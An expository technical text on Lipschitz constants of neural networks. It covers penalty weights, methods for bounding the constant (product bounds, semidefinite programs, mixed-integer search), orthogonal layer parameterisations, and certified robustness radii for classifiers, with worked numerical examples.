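Two training examples are enough to show the full range of effects that a penalty's weight λ can have on the slope. Let the target output be 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, with the average squared error as the loss. If the slope may not exceed s, where s is at most 3, the best outputs are 1.5 − s/2 and 1.5 + s/2, with a loss of (3 − s)²/4. Adding the penalty λs to this loss and minimising over s gives s = 3 − 2λ for weights up to 1.5. A tiny weight gives a slope near 3, the smallest slope that fits both points exactly. A weight of 0.5 gives a slope of 2, and any weight of 1.5 or more gives a constant output of 1.5.

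Bungert and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty weight λ by training a network to learn a curve from 100 noisy examples in three separate intervals. With λ = 10, the network was very smooth but fitted poorly, especially at the ends. With smaller values of λ, it came steadily closer to the true curve. With λ = 0 it oscillated strongly in the gaps between the intervals, but with λ = 10⁻¹⁰ it did not. A penalty this small has almost no effect on a single training step. Training at λ = 10⁻¹⁰ started from the network trained at a larger λ, and they consider this gradual reduction necessary to reach the flattest fit.

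Their classification tests, in which the program adjusts λ to keep training accuracy near a target, also covered targets of 95% and 85%.

| Images | Target for training accuracy | Final λ | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 0.01 | 90.7% | 24.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 90% | 3.91 | 91.6% | 36.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 85% | 9.82 | 87.2% | 37.7% |
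| Clothing | 95% | 0.18 | 91.9% | 9.1% |
| Clothing | 90% | 0.74 | 88.9% | 13.0% |
| Clothing | 85% | 4.18 | 83.1% | 14.9% |

Lowering the target from 90% to 85% raised accuracy under attack by at most two points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by four to six. The same 90% target led to a weight about five times as large for digits as for clothing, so a weight that suits one task and network may not suit another. Choosing λ this way controls the accuracy but not the Lipschitz constant.

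### Measured effects in gradient penalties

For a Wasserstein critic, the violation that a squared penalty leaves has a simple formula. Zhou and colleagues suppose that training can set the critic's largest slope k directly. The gap between the average scores of real and generated examples is then kW, where W is the Wasserstein distance. Maximising kW − λ(k − 1)² gives

k = 1 + W/(2λ).

In the earlier example with real data at 0 and generated data at 10, W = 10, and the common setting λ = 10 gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 1. Once the generator improves enough to bring W down to 1, the same λ gives a slope of 1.05. The excess slope therefore changes during training even though λ is fixed. An absolute-value penalty would give a slope of exactly 1 for any λ above W, because W is the Lagrange multiplier for the slope limit. If λ were below W, the gap would grow faster than the penalty and the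 slope would increase without bound.

*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov, 2017) measured how λ affects image quality. It compared the two-sided penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues, which pulls every sampled slope towards 1, with a one-sided version that penalises only slopes above 1. The Inception score in the table uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the generated images are. Higher scores are better.

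| λ | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

Differences of about 0.1 are within the variation between sets of images, but both penalties did worse at the two largest weights. The penalties differed more clearly on small artificial datasets, where the two-sided penalty made training unstable at λ = 5 and failed to produce a good critic at λ = 10, while the one-sided penalty worked at 10 and even at 100. Petzka and colleagues explain this by the fact that the two-sided penalty also penalizes slopes below 1. A Lipschitz limit allows such slopes, and the best critic may need them between some real and generated examples, but a large λ in the two-sided penalty forces them up toward 1.

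The effect of the weight λ also depends on the target slope. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) varied both in a system that learns to copy an expert's behaviour. With a target of 0, the agent learned poorly unless λ was very small, but with a target of 1, a smaller λ made the results worse.

### What goes wrong at large weights

When λ is large, the sum of the loss and the penalty curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, which optimisers handle badly. The one-weight example shows this if it is given a second weight, θ₂, with its own loss (θ₂ − 3)² and no limit. With a squared penalty on the first weight and λ = 999, gradient descent is stable only for step sizes below 0.001. At that step size, reducing the error in θ₂ to 1% of its starting value takes about 2,300 steps. Without the penalty, a step size of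 0.5 would remove that error in one step. The condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is 1,000 here, and in a two-variable example in *Penalty methods* it is about 25/4 times the penalty weight. The usual remedy is to raise λ gradually, starting each round from the previous solution.

A large penalty weight can also flatten the network's output. A penalty on the Lipschitz constant itself does so by design, as the case of infinite λ shows. A penalty on violations shouldn't, because many varied functions satisfy the limit, but a single oversized step can have the same effect. For example, if the one-weight network is replaced by f(x) = ReLU(θx) and training starts at θ = 3 with a squared penalty and λ = 99, the slope of the total is 198, so a step size of 0.1 moves θ to −16.8. The network then outputs zero on the whole interval, with zero violation and a loss of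 9. Small changes in θ no longer affect the output, so training stops.

When a network must meet several limits, a penalty can fix one violation by causing another. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) points out that a limit the network already meets has zero penalty and zero gradient, so the penalty does not stop the network from moving toward breaking that limit while training corrects a different one.

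The most serious failure for a guarantee over all inputs occurs when training reaches the minimum loss and the network still violates the constraint. Suppose the training examples lie on the line y = 3x at intervals of 0.1, the slope must not exceed 1, and the penalty measures the slope only at those points. A ReLU network can be flat around each point and climb by 0.3 over a width of 0.01 in each gap between points. It fits every example and has no measured violation, so its total loss is zero, the global minimum for every λ, yet its Lipschitz constant is 30. The straight line has a Lipschitz constant of only 3, but it violates the limit at every measured point, so raising λ increases its loss while the ReLU network's loss stays at zero.

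Training may never produce a network this contrived, but milder cases occur. In Min and Azizan's function-learning task, where the training points covered only the middle of the interval, the largest violation rose from 3.16 without a penalty to 3.70 with the soft penalty. In their vehicle task, the penalty reduced the largest violation from 157.6 to 6.9, probably because training simulated complete drives and so covered the positions the vehicle reaches.

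### A price or a limit

The weight sets how strongly training penalizes a violation, and the data determine how large the violation will be. In the example with two training points, λ = 0.5 gives a slope of 2. If the second output were 4 instead of 3, the same weight would give a slope of 3. Limiting the slope to 2 would give a slope of 2 in both cases, but the loss would rise from 0.25 to 1 with the larger output.

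Ramirez and colleagues argue that the choice between a weight and a limit also affects accountability. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit openly changes what the network has to satisfy. Weights are still reasonable for preferences without a clear threshold. For a firm requirement, the developer needs a stated limit and a sound bound, such as the product bound, to check against it.

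## How can the Lipschitz constant of a given network be bounded?

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a trained network's layers gives a sound bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and a computer can do this in a fraction of a second. Tighter bounds take longer to compute because they account for how the layers interact.

The product bound follows from what happens when one function feeds another. If f stretches distances by at most a factor F and g by at most a factor G, then

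‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ G·‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ G·F·‖x − y‖.

Luo and colleagues give this rule for the usual norms. Biases don't affect the bound because they shift both values equally, and a ReLU layer's factor is 1. In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms. The computed product is a valid bound as long as the program doesn't underestimate any of those norms.

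For the example network, this gives √3·√3 = 3, which is 34% above the true constant of √5. The bound is too high because no change in the input gets the largest possible stretch from both layers. The change that the first layer stretches most comes out as (1, −1, −2), and these entries partly cancel when the second layer adds them.

These losses multiply with depth. If each of 100 layers loosens the bound by a factor of 1.5, the final bound is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times too high. Kuang and colleagues cite measured gaps from a factor of about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

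### Rescaling the units

Part of the gap comes from the choice of weights used to represent the function. Since ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for any positive c, dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and multiplying its outgoing weights by c changes the spectral norms but not the function the network computes.

With factors (1, 1, √2) for the three units of the example network, the third row of the first matrix becomes (−1, 1)/√2 and the output weights become (1, 1, √2). The two spectral norms are then √2 and 2, so the product bound falls from 3 to √8 ≈ 2.83. No other choice of factors gives a lower product for this network. A bad choice can make the bound much larger. For example, a factor of 1,000 on the first unit raises it to about 1,618. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds.

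### Units that cannot act together

Rescaling does nothing for a network such as

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y),

which Kuang and colleagues use to show how far off the product can be. Since y is never negative, the second unit never switches on, and z is always 0. The true constant is 0, but the product bound is 10⁶. It multiplies the largest slope of one unit by the largest slope of the other, although no input produces both.

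Biases can have the same effect within a single layer. Suppose 100 units all receive x with weight 1, and their output weights alternate between 1 and −1. The product bound is √100·√100 = 100, whatever the biases are. If all the biases are equal, the units cancel in pairs and the output is constant. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, then for x between −1 and 1 only the units with bias 1 are on, and the slope has size 50. A method that doesn't use the biases returns the same bound for both networks, so that bound must be at least 50 to be sound. The most widely used of the tighter methods also has this limitation.

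### Semidefinite bounds

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method called LipSDP, which uses one more fact about the activation function than the product bound does. Suppose two inputs to the example network differ by d = (d₁, d₂). Let uᵢ be the resulting difference in what goes into hidden unit i, and vᵢ the difference in what comes out. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so vᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ, and

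vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0.

The product bound uses only |vᵢ| ≤ |uᵢ|, which would also hold for an activation that falls when its input rises. The quadratic inequality rules out such activations, which matters when the units' contributions have opposite signs. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), the bound from |vᵢ| ≤ |uᵢ| is at best 3 + 2 = 5, the bound from the quadratic inequality is 3, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

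The goal is the smallest ρ for which (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)² ≤ ρ(d₁² + d₂²), since √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound. LipSDP gives each unit a non-negative multiplier tᵢ and requires that

ρ(d₁² + d₂²) − (v₁ + v₂ + v₃)² − 2·[t₁v₁(u₁ − v₁) + t₂v₂(u₂ − v₂) + t₃v₃(u₃ − v₃)] ≥ 0

for all real numbers d₁, d₂, v₁, v₂ and v₃, whether or not the network can produce them. For differences that the network does produce, the sum in square brackets is at least 0. The first two terms alone must then be at least 0 as well, which is the inequality wanted.

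The left side is a quadratic expression in five numbers, so a symmetric 5 × 5 matrix describes it, and it is never negative exactly when that matrix has no negative eigenvalue. For any network with one hidden layer, first weight matrix W, output matrix V and a diagonal matrix T of multipliers, the matrix has the blocks

| | |
|---|---|
| ρI | −WᵀT |
| −TW | 2T − VᵀV |

and every further hidden layer adds a row and a column of blocks. Minimising ρ under such an eigenvalue condition is a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time.

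On the example network, the multipliers 5, 5/2 and 5/3 satisfy the condition with ρ = 5, so LipSDP finds the exact constant, √5. No smaller ρ can work, because in the steepest direction, d = (−1, 2), the differences are v = (0, 2, 3) and the expression is already 5·5 − 25 − 0 = 0.

The exact result is partly luck, because the semidefinite condition contains no biases. Consider ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1). Its first unit is on only for x > 1 and its second only for x < −1, so they are never on together and the Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP returns 2. Fazlyab and colleagues judged their bounds on small digit classifiers to be almost exact because they were close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. They took this norm to be a lower limit on the true constant, but for the two-unit network it is 2, which is above the true constant of 1. The norm is therefore not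 a valid lower limit for ReLU networks, and a bound close to it may still be loose.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions that differ in the number of multipliers. The version that takes the least computation has one multiplier per layer and gives a bound of 2.35 on the example network. The next has one per unit. The third, which takes the most computation, adds a multiplier for every pair of units, and Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that it is unsound. Their counterexample is a network with two hidden units that closely follows a cosine curve. Its slopes reach about 0.93, yet the paired version accepts any positive number as a Lipschitz bound for it. That version assumes that if one unit's input rises by more than another's, its output does too. This is false for ReLUs. Raising one unit's input from −1.5 to 0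 leaves its output at 0, while raising another's from 0 to 1 increases its output by 1. The other two versions are sound because they don't rely on this assumption.

With one multiplier per unit, LipSDP took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000 units, so six times as many units took about 140 times as long. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. This took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 layers of 100 units, but each split brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

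The method also needs an activation whose slope stays between known limits in each coordinate. Some networks instead sort their units' values in small groups, and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives inequalities that extend the method to these networks.

### One layer at a time

ECLipsE, a method by Yuezhu Xu and S. Sivaranjani, replaces the single large matrix condition with a chain of small ones. It measures the difference between two inputs with a weighted length, zᵀMz, where the matrix M makes some directions count more than others. At the input, M is the identity matrix, so the weighted length is the ordinary squared length. For each hidden layer with weights W, the program chooses a diagonal matrix Λ of multipliers and computes

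M_new = Λ − ¼·ΛW·M_old⁻¹·WᵀΛ.

Kuang and colleagues derive from the slope inequality that the weighted length of the difference then never grows from one layer to the next. The program finds the largest F for which F times the squared change in output is at most the weighted length after the last hidden layer. The Lipschitz bound is 1/√F. The intermediate lengths cancel along the chain of inequalities, whereas the product bound multiplies a worst case from every layer.

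Splitting the matrix condition in this way is exact, but ECLipsE loosens the bound by choosing the multipliers one layer at a time, without using any weight matrix beyond the next one. LipSDP chooses them all together, so its best bound is always at least as tight as ECLipsE's. However, the computation ECLipsE needs grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the method to activations such as the leaky ReLU, whose slope never falls to zero. It also includes a version that computes the multiplier from a formula and so needs no solver. The table compares the methods described so far on the example network.

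| Method | Bound | Excess over √5 |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3 | 34% |
| Product bound after the best rescaling | 2.83 | 26% |
| Semidefinite condition, multiplier from the formula | 2.47 | 10% |
| Semidefinite condition, one optimised multiplier per layer | 2.35 | 5% |
| Semidefinite condition, one optimised multiplier per unit | 2.24 | 0% |

Kuang and colleagues compared three of these approaches on a classifier for handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 units. The product bound was 26.78. Rescaling, with factors found by a standard optimiser, lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement over the product bound in about a ninth of the time. They report that the remaining gap between the two methods almost disappears for networks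 trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Nobody computed the true constant of the digit classifier, so all three bounds could be far above it.

A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant L gives a stronger robustness guarantee. Fazlyab and colleagues show that a classifier's answer cannot change under any perturbation shorter than margin/(√2·L), where the √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. For an image with a margin of 5, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.13 and the ECLipsE bound certifies 0.20.

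The product bound often remains the only practical choice for large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse, despite years of work on splitting and faster solvers.

### Bounds for part of the input space

If the guarantee only has to hold near a given input, many units may be unable to switch on or off, and the program can use this. At the point (0.5, −0.5), the inputs to the example network's three units are 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Within a distance of 0.3 from that point, the first two inputs can change by at most 0.3 and the third by at most 0.3·√2 ≈ 0.42. The first unit therefore stays on and the other two stay off, so the network equals x₁ in this region and its local Lipschitz constant is 1, less than half the global one.

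With a radius of 0.6, the first two units can switch but the third still cannot. The remaining function is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and its product bound of √2 is again the exact local constant. Once the radius exceeds 0.71, all three units can switch, and the advantage is gone.

Xu and Sivaranjani build this calculation into their chain. At each layer, the program uses the current M to bound how far each unit's input can move from its value at the centre, then narrows that unit's range of slopes. The resulting bound depends on the biases, because they affect the values at the centre. Xu and Sivaranjani tested the method on several networks, including random ones with up to 25 layers of 60 units, and report much tighter bounds than global methods give. For very small regions, the bounds come close to the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, which is a lower limit on any valid bound.

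Bound propagation takes less computation and finds an interval for each quantity in turn. The program computes the range of every unit's input over the region, uses it to set the unit's slope to 0, 1 or the whole interval between them, and then bounds each entry of the gradient. On the whole square, the example network's slopes s₁, s₂ and s₃ can each lie between 0 and 1. The gradient is (s₁ − s₃, s₂ + s₃), so its first entry lies between −1 and 1 and its second between 0 and 2. Its length is therefore at most √(1 + 4) = √5, which is the exact Lipschitz constant in this example.

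The same calculation is loose for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where it also gives √5 but the true constant is 2. The plain product bound is exact here, so a more elaborate method is not always tighter. It is safe to run several sound methods and keep the lowest result, since each gives a valid upper bound.

### Searching for the exact value

Branch and bound removes the looseness by splitting the region. In the last example, the program can split the plane along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. On the side where the first unit is off, the gradient's length is at most √2. On the other side, the bound is still √5, so the program splits that side along x₁ − x₂ = 0. The gradient is (2, 0) where both units are on and (1, 1) where only the first is on. The largest length is therefore 2, and the search ends. The program can discard any part whose bound is below a slope it has already found elsewhere, so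 it rarely has to visit every piece. In the worst case, the number of parts still doubles with each unit, as the hardness theorems suggest.

Jordan and Dimakis let a general-purpose solver organise the search. Their method, LipMIP, writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, which optimises a linear function under linear inequalities while some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit gets a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the two inequalities

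z ≤ u·a and z ≥ l·(1 − a)

force a to be 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. Similar inequalities describe how the slopes combine from layer to layer, and the solver looks for the input with the largest gradient norm.

For ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), LipMIP finds the correct value of 1, because no x allows both variables to be 1. Its answer can be too high if several units switch at exactly the same inputs, but this happens only for exceptional weights. LipMIP requires a bounded domain. Jordan and Dimakis worked it out in detail for the sum norm and the maximum norm, which linear inequalities can express. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

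Polynomial optimisation can also bound the Lipschitz constant. For the example network, the squared length of the gradient is (s₁ − s₃)² + (s₂ + s₃)², a polynomial in the three slopes, and its maximum for slopes between 0 and 1 is 5. Maximising a polynomial is NP-hard in general, but semidefinite programs can bound the maximum from above. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) lists a first version of this method for sparse networks with smooth activations and a later one that describes the ReLU's slope with polynomial constraints.

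Kuang and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Felix Biertümpfel, Bin Hu and Peter Seiler that combines the semidefinite bound with an exponential-time search to tighten the bound.

### How far off the estimates are

We can use an exact method to measure the error of all the others. Jordan and Dimakis measured these errors, relative to the exact constant, for classifiers with 60 hidden units that tell handwritten 1s from 7s and for networks with 70 hidden units trained on artificial data. The region was a small box for the digits, where each pixel could change by at most 0.1, and the whole ten-dimensional unit cube for the artificial data.

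| Method | Type of result | Digits, small box: time | Digits: error | Artificial data, whole cube: time | Artificial data: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope at random points | Lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 69 s | 0% | 39 s | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractional on/off variables | Upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
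| Bound propagation | Upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| Product bound | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

Which sound method gives the tightest bound depends on the region. In the small box, many units could not switch, and bound propagation gave a tighter bound than LipSDP in about a ten-thousandth of the time. Over the whole cube, most units could switch, and LipSDP's bound was far tighter. The comparison puts LipSDP at somewhat of a disadvantage because it bounds the Euclidean constant over all of space. A change of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 2.8, so converting LipSDP's result to the maximum norm can loosen the bound by a factor of up to 28.

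LipMIP's running times varied widely. For the digit classifiers, the standard deviation was 70 seconds, as large as the average. Jordan and Dimakis doubt that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is feasible for networks with millions of parameters, so the errors of the cheaper methods on such networks remain unknown.

Unlike the sound methods, CLEVER does not guarantee an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It samples the slope at random points in the region and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest slope from the largest sampled values. It works for almost any network and norm, but its estimate can be too low or too high, as the table shows. A user who relied on an estimate 37% below the true constant would claim a safe radius about 59% larger than the exact constant supports. CLEVER is therefore useful for comparing networks or checking whether a sound bound is roughly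 right, but not for certification.

Loose bounds can also mislead people about the effects of training. Jordan and Dimakis tracked several estimates of the constant and found that their errors grew as the network trained. They used LipMIP to track the true constant, which rose during training under every scheme they tried. Penalizing large weights made it higher than using no penalty, even though smaller weights lower the product bound. Adversarial training kept the constant lowest. These results come from one small artificial dataset and may not hold elsewhere.

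## How are networks trained to have a known Lipschitz bound?

A developer who controls the training can build the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so each layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The product bound is then 1 whatever the network learns, and nobody has to analyse the finished network to find it. To allow a larger constant L, the developer multiplies the output by L.

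Orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I, suit this purpose best. They preserve every length, so the product bound for a chain of them is exact. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.5 also has spectral norm 1, but ten such layers can shrink the difference between two inputs by a factor of 1,024, and the bound of 1 then greatly overestimates the change in the output.

### Penalising or correcting the weights

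Parseval networks, which Brau and colleagues describe as an early method, add the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss for each weight matrix, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. With the right step size, one gradient step on this penalty alone turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. During training, however, the task loss pulls the weights away from orthogonality, so they only get close to it. If each of 100 layers has norm 1.01, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 2.7 instead of 1.

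*Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk et al., 2018) instead corrects the weights after every update. If a matrix's norm exceeds a limit c, the method divides the matrix by ‖W‖/c. A network with d layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most cᵈ. With c = 1, the correction divides both layers of the example network by √3 and turns f into f/3. The true constant of f/3 is √5/3 ≈ 0.75, about a quarter below the bound of 1.

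The limit holds only if the program computes the norm correctly. For the Euclidean norm, Gouk and colleagues use the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. Starting from (1, 0), the estimates for the example network's first matrix are 1.41, 1.67 and 1.725, and the true value is 1.732. Stopping before the estimates converge always gives too low a value, so the corrected matrix still slightly exceeds the limit. For the sum norm and the maximum norm, the program can compute the exact value with only a few additions.

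The correction also improved ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, it raised the accuracy of a 19-layer network with batch normalisation from 64.2% to 70.2%. But Gouk and colleagues tuned c for accuracy, and even a modest c allows a large Lipschitz constant in a deep network. With c set to 1.5 for each layer, the constant can reach about 2,200 over 19 layers.

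### Formulas that only produce valid weights

A parameterisation lets gradient descent change a matrix θ freely. The layer itself uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed formula whose output always meets the Lipschitz limit. Spectral normalisation, the simplest case, sets W = θ/‖θ‖. After training, the developer can compute W once and store it, so a dense layer built this way runs as fast as an ordinary one.

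The Cayley transform produces orthogonal matrices. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A, and then computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists. If (I + A)x were zero for some x, then xᵀx + xᵀAx would be zero too, but xᵀAx is zero for every such A, so x itself would have to be zero. To check that W is orthogonal, note that transposing I − A gives I + A, and vice versa. Therefore

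WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors can change places, because both orders give I − A². Everything then cancels, leaving I.

If θ has the rows (3, 1) and (1.5, −2), then A has the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and W has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. In two dimensions, the transform can produce every rotation except the half turn, which it only approaches as the entries of A grow. The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns every such A into an orthogonal matrix, and it can produce the half turn.

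Some formulas avoid inverses. AOL (almost-orthogonal layers) divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. For the example network's first matrix, θᵀθ has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Both sums are 3, so AOL divides both columns by √3, which is exactly the matrix's norm. In other cases it divides by more than necessary. For example, a matrix with three unit columns at 120 degrees to one another ends up with norm 0.87 instead of 1.

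SLL (semidefinite-programming-based Lipschitz layers) instead adds a correction to the layer's input:

x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D is a diagonal matrix of sums like those in AOL. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere.

The Sandwich layer constrains its weights to satisfy LipSDP's semidefinite condition. Kuang and colleagues describe it as parameterising the set of networks that LipSDP accepts, so it lets a network use more of the permitted sensitivity than the product bound does. For a bound of 1, LipSDP's condition allows the example network f to be scaled to f/√5, while the product bound allows at most f/√8, even with the best rescaling of the network's units.

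For convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, the developer can use a Fourier transform to split the convolution into one small matrix per frequency, then apply the Cayley transform to each matrix. The layer then needs a forward and an inverse Fourier transform every time it runs.

### Staying on the set of orthogonal matrices

An optimiser can also keep the weights orthogonal without a formula inside the network. An ordinary gradient step doesn't preserve orthogonality. From the identity matrix, a step of 0.1 in the direction of a rotation gives the rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1), each with norm 1.005, and the excess builds up over many steps. The optimiser instead removes the part of the gradient that would change lengths and multiplies the current matrix by the exponential of what remains. This exponential is orthogonal, so the product is too.

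Computing the exponential at every step is slow. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) observe that large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of the series are enough. They use I + A + A²/2 when the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05. A single step then changes the norm by at most about two parts in ten million. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, which removes the accumulated error.

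### From a margin to a certified radius

The safe radius used earlier, margin/(√2·L), takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose a classifier's vector of scores F has Lipschitz constant at most L. At some input the highest score is F_y, and the margin over the runner-up is M. The difference F_y − F_j is the product of F with a vector that has a 1 in position y, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. If the input moves by a distance r, F moves by at most L·r, and the difference changes by at most √2·L·r. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

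M/(√2·L).

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the radius is 0.71. For a classifier that outputs a single score and predicts the class from its sign, the radius is |f(x)|/L, without the factor of √2.

A large margin doesn't show that a classifier is robust unless L is also known. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one photograph. A standard network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the photograph. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

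Halving L doesn't increase the radius if M halves too, as happens when every score is divided by 2. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this fact to answer the objection that 1-Lipschitz networks classify less well. Any network g has some finite constant L, so g/L is 1-Lipschitz, and it gives the same answers and resists the same attacks as g. They also prove that for any two-class classifier whose classes occupy closed regions, some 1-Lipschitz function makes the same decisions and has a certified radius equal to the true distance to the decision boundary.

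Fixing the Lipschitz bound L prevents training from lowering the loss indefinitely by scaling up the network's output. For f(x) = wx with one example of each class, at 1 and −1, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ). This loss keeps falling as w grows, although the decision boundary stays at 0 and the true safe radius stays at 1. With L fixed, training can raise the margins only by moving the boundary or by making the network steeper where its slope is below L.

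### Setting the target, the offset and the temperature

Networks with bounded layers usually train on a modified cross-entropy loss. For two classes, it is

t · ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)),

where M is now the margin of the correct class, negative if the network is wrong. The offset m is the margin that training aims for, and the temperature t sets how sharply the loss levels off beyond it. A natural choice of m is √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius to certify. For ε = 36/255 ≈ 0.14, a common choice for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, this gives m = 0.2 at L = 1.

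The next table gives the rate at which the loss falls as one example's margin rises. Examples with a higher rate have more influence on the next update.

| Offset m | Temperature t | M = −0.5 (wrong) | M = 0 | M = 0.5 | M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

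The first row is ordinary cross-entropy. An image with a margin of 1 still has over 40% of the influence of a misclassified one, so training gives up some correct answers to enlarge margins that are already large. Lowering t focuses training on images near the boundary, which favours accuracy. Raising m shifts the focus back towards larger radii.

This trade also depends on L, as a small example shows. Suppose one positive example lies at x = 0 and ten negative ones lie at x = 1, and the loss for each example is the amount by which its score falls short of m. This loss is the limit of the formula above as t approaches 0. The table gives the best function with slope at most L.

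| L | m | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Correct answers | Certified radius where correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 11 of 11 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 10 of 11 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 10 of 11 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 11 of 11 | 0.5 |

The larger offset misclassifies the single positive example and moves the boundary from 0.5 to −1. Dividing L by four at the same offset has the same effect as multiplying m by four. Multiplying L, m and t by the same number changes neither the decisions nor the radii, so only the ratios m/L and t/L matter. A developer can therefore fix L at 1 and tune m and t.

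Béthune and colleagues conclude that the loss, not the Lipschitz limit, controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They trained small 1-Lipschitz networks with 0.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Changing the settings of three losses moved the networks along a curve from high accuracy to high robustness, and the most accurate network reached 88.2% on validation images. When the loss temperature is very high, training approaches the classifier with the largest average margin. This classifier is the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, and it can be barely better than guessing. When the temperature is very low, training behaves as if it were unconstrained. Another 1-Lipschitz network learned random labels for CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy, so the limit does not stop a network from fitting even meaningless data.

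This settles where a network lies on the curve, but the architecture and the training data still affect how good the whole curve is.

### LipNeXt and earlier models

Until recently, networks with built-in bounds were small, but LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, has up to two billion weights. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its filter has one non-zero entry, 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and flip its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%, because information can no longer pass between neighbouring pixels.

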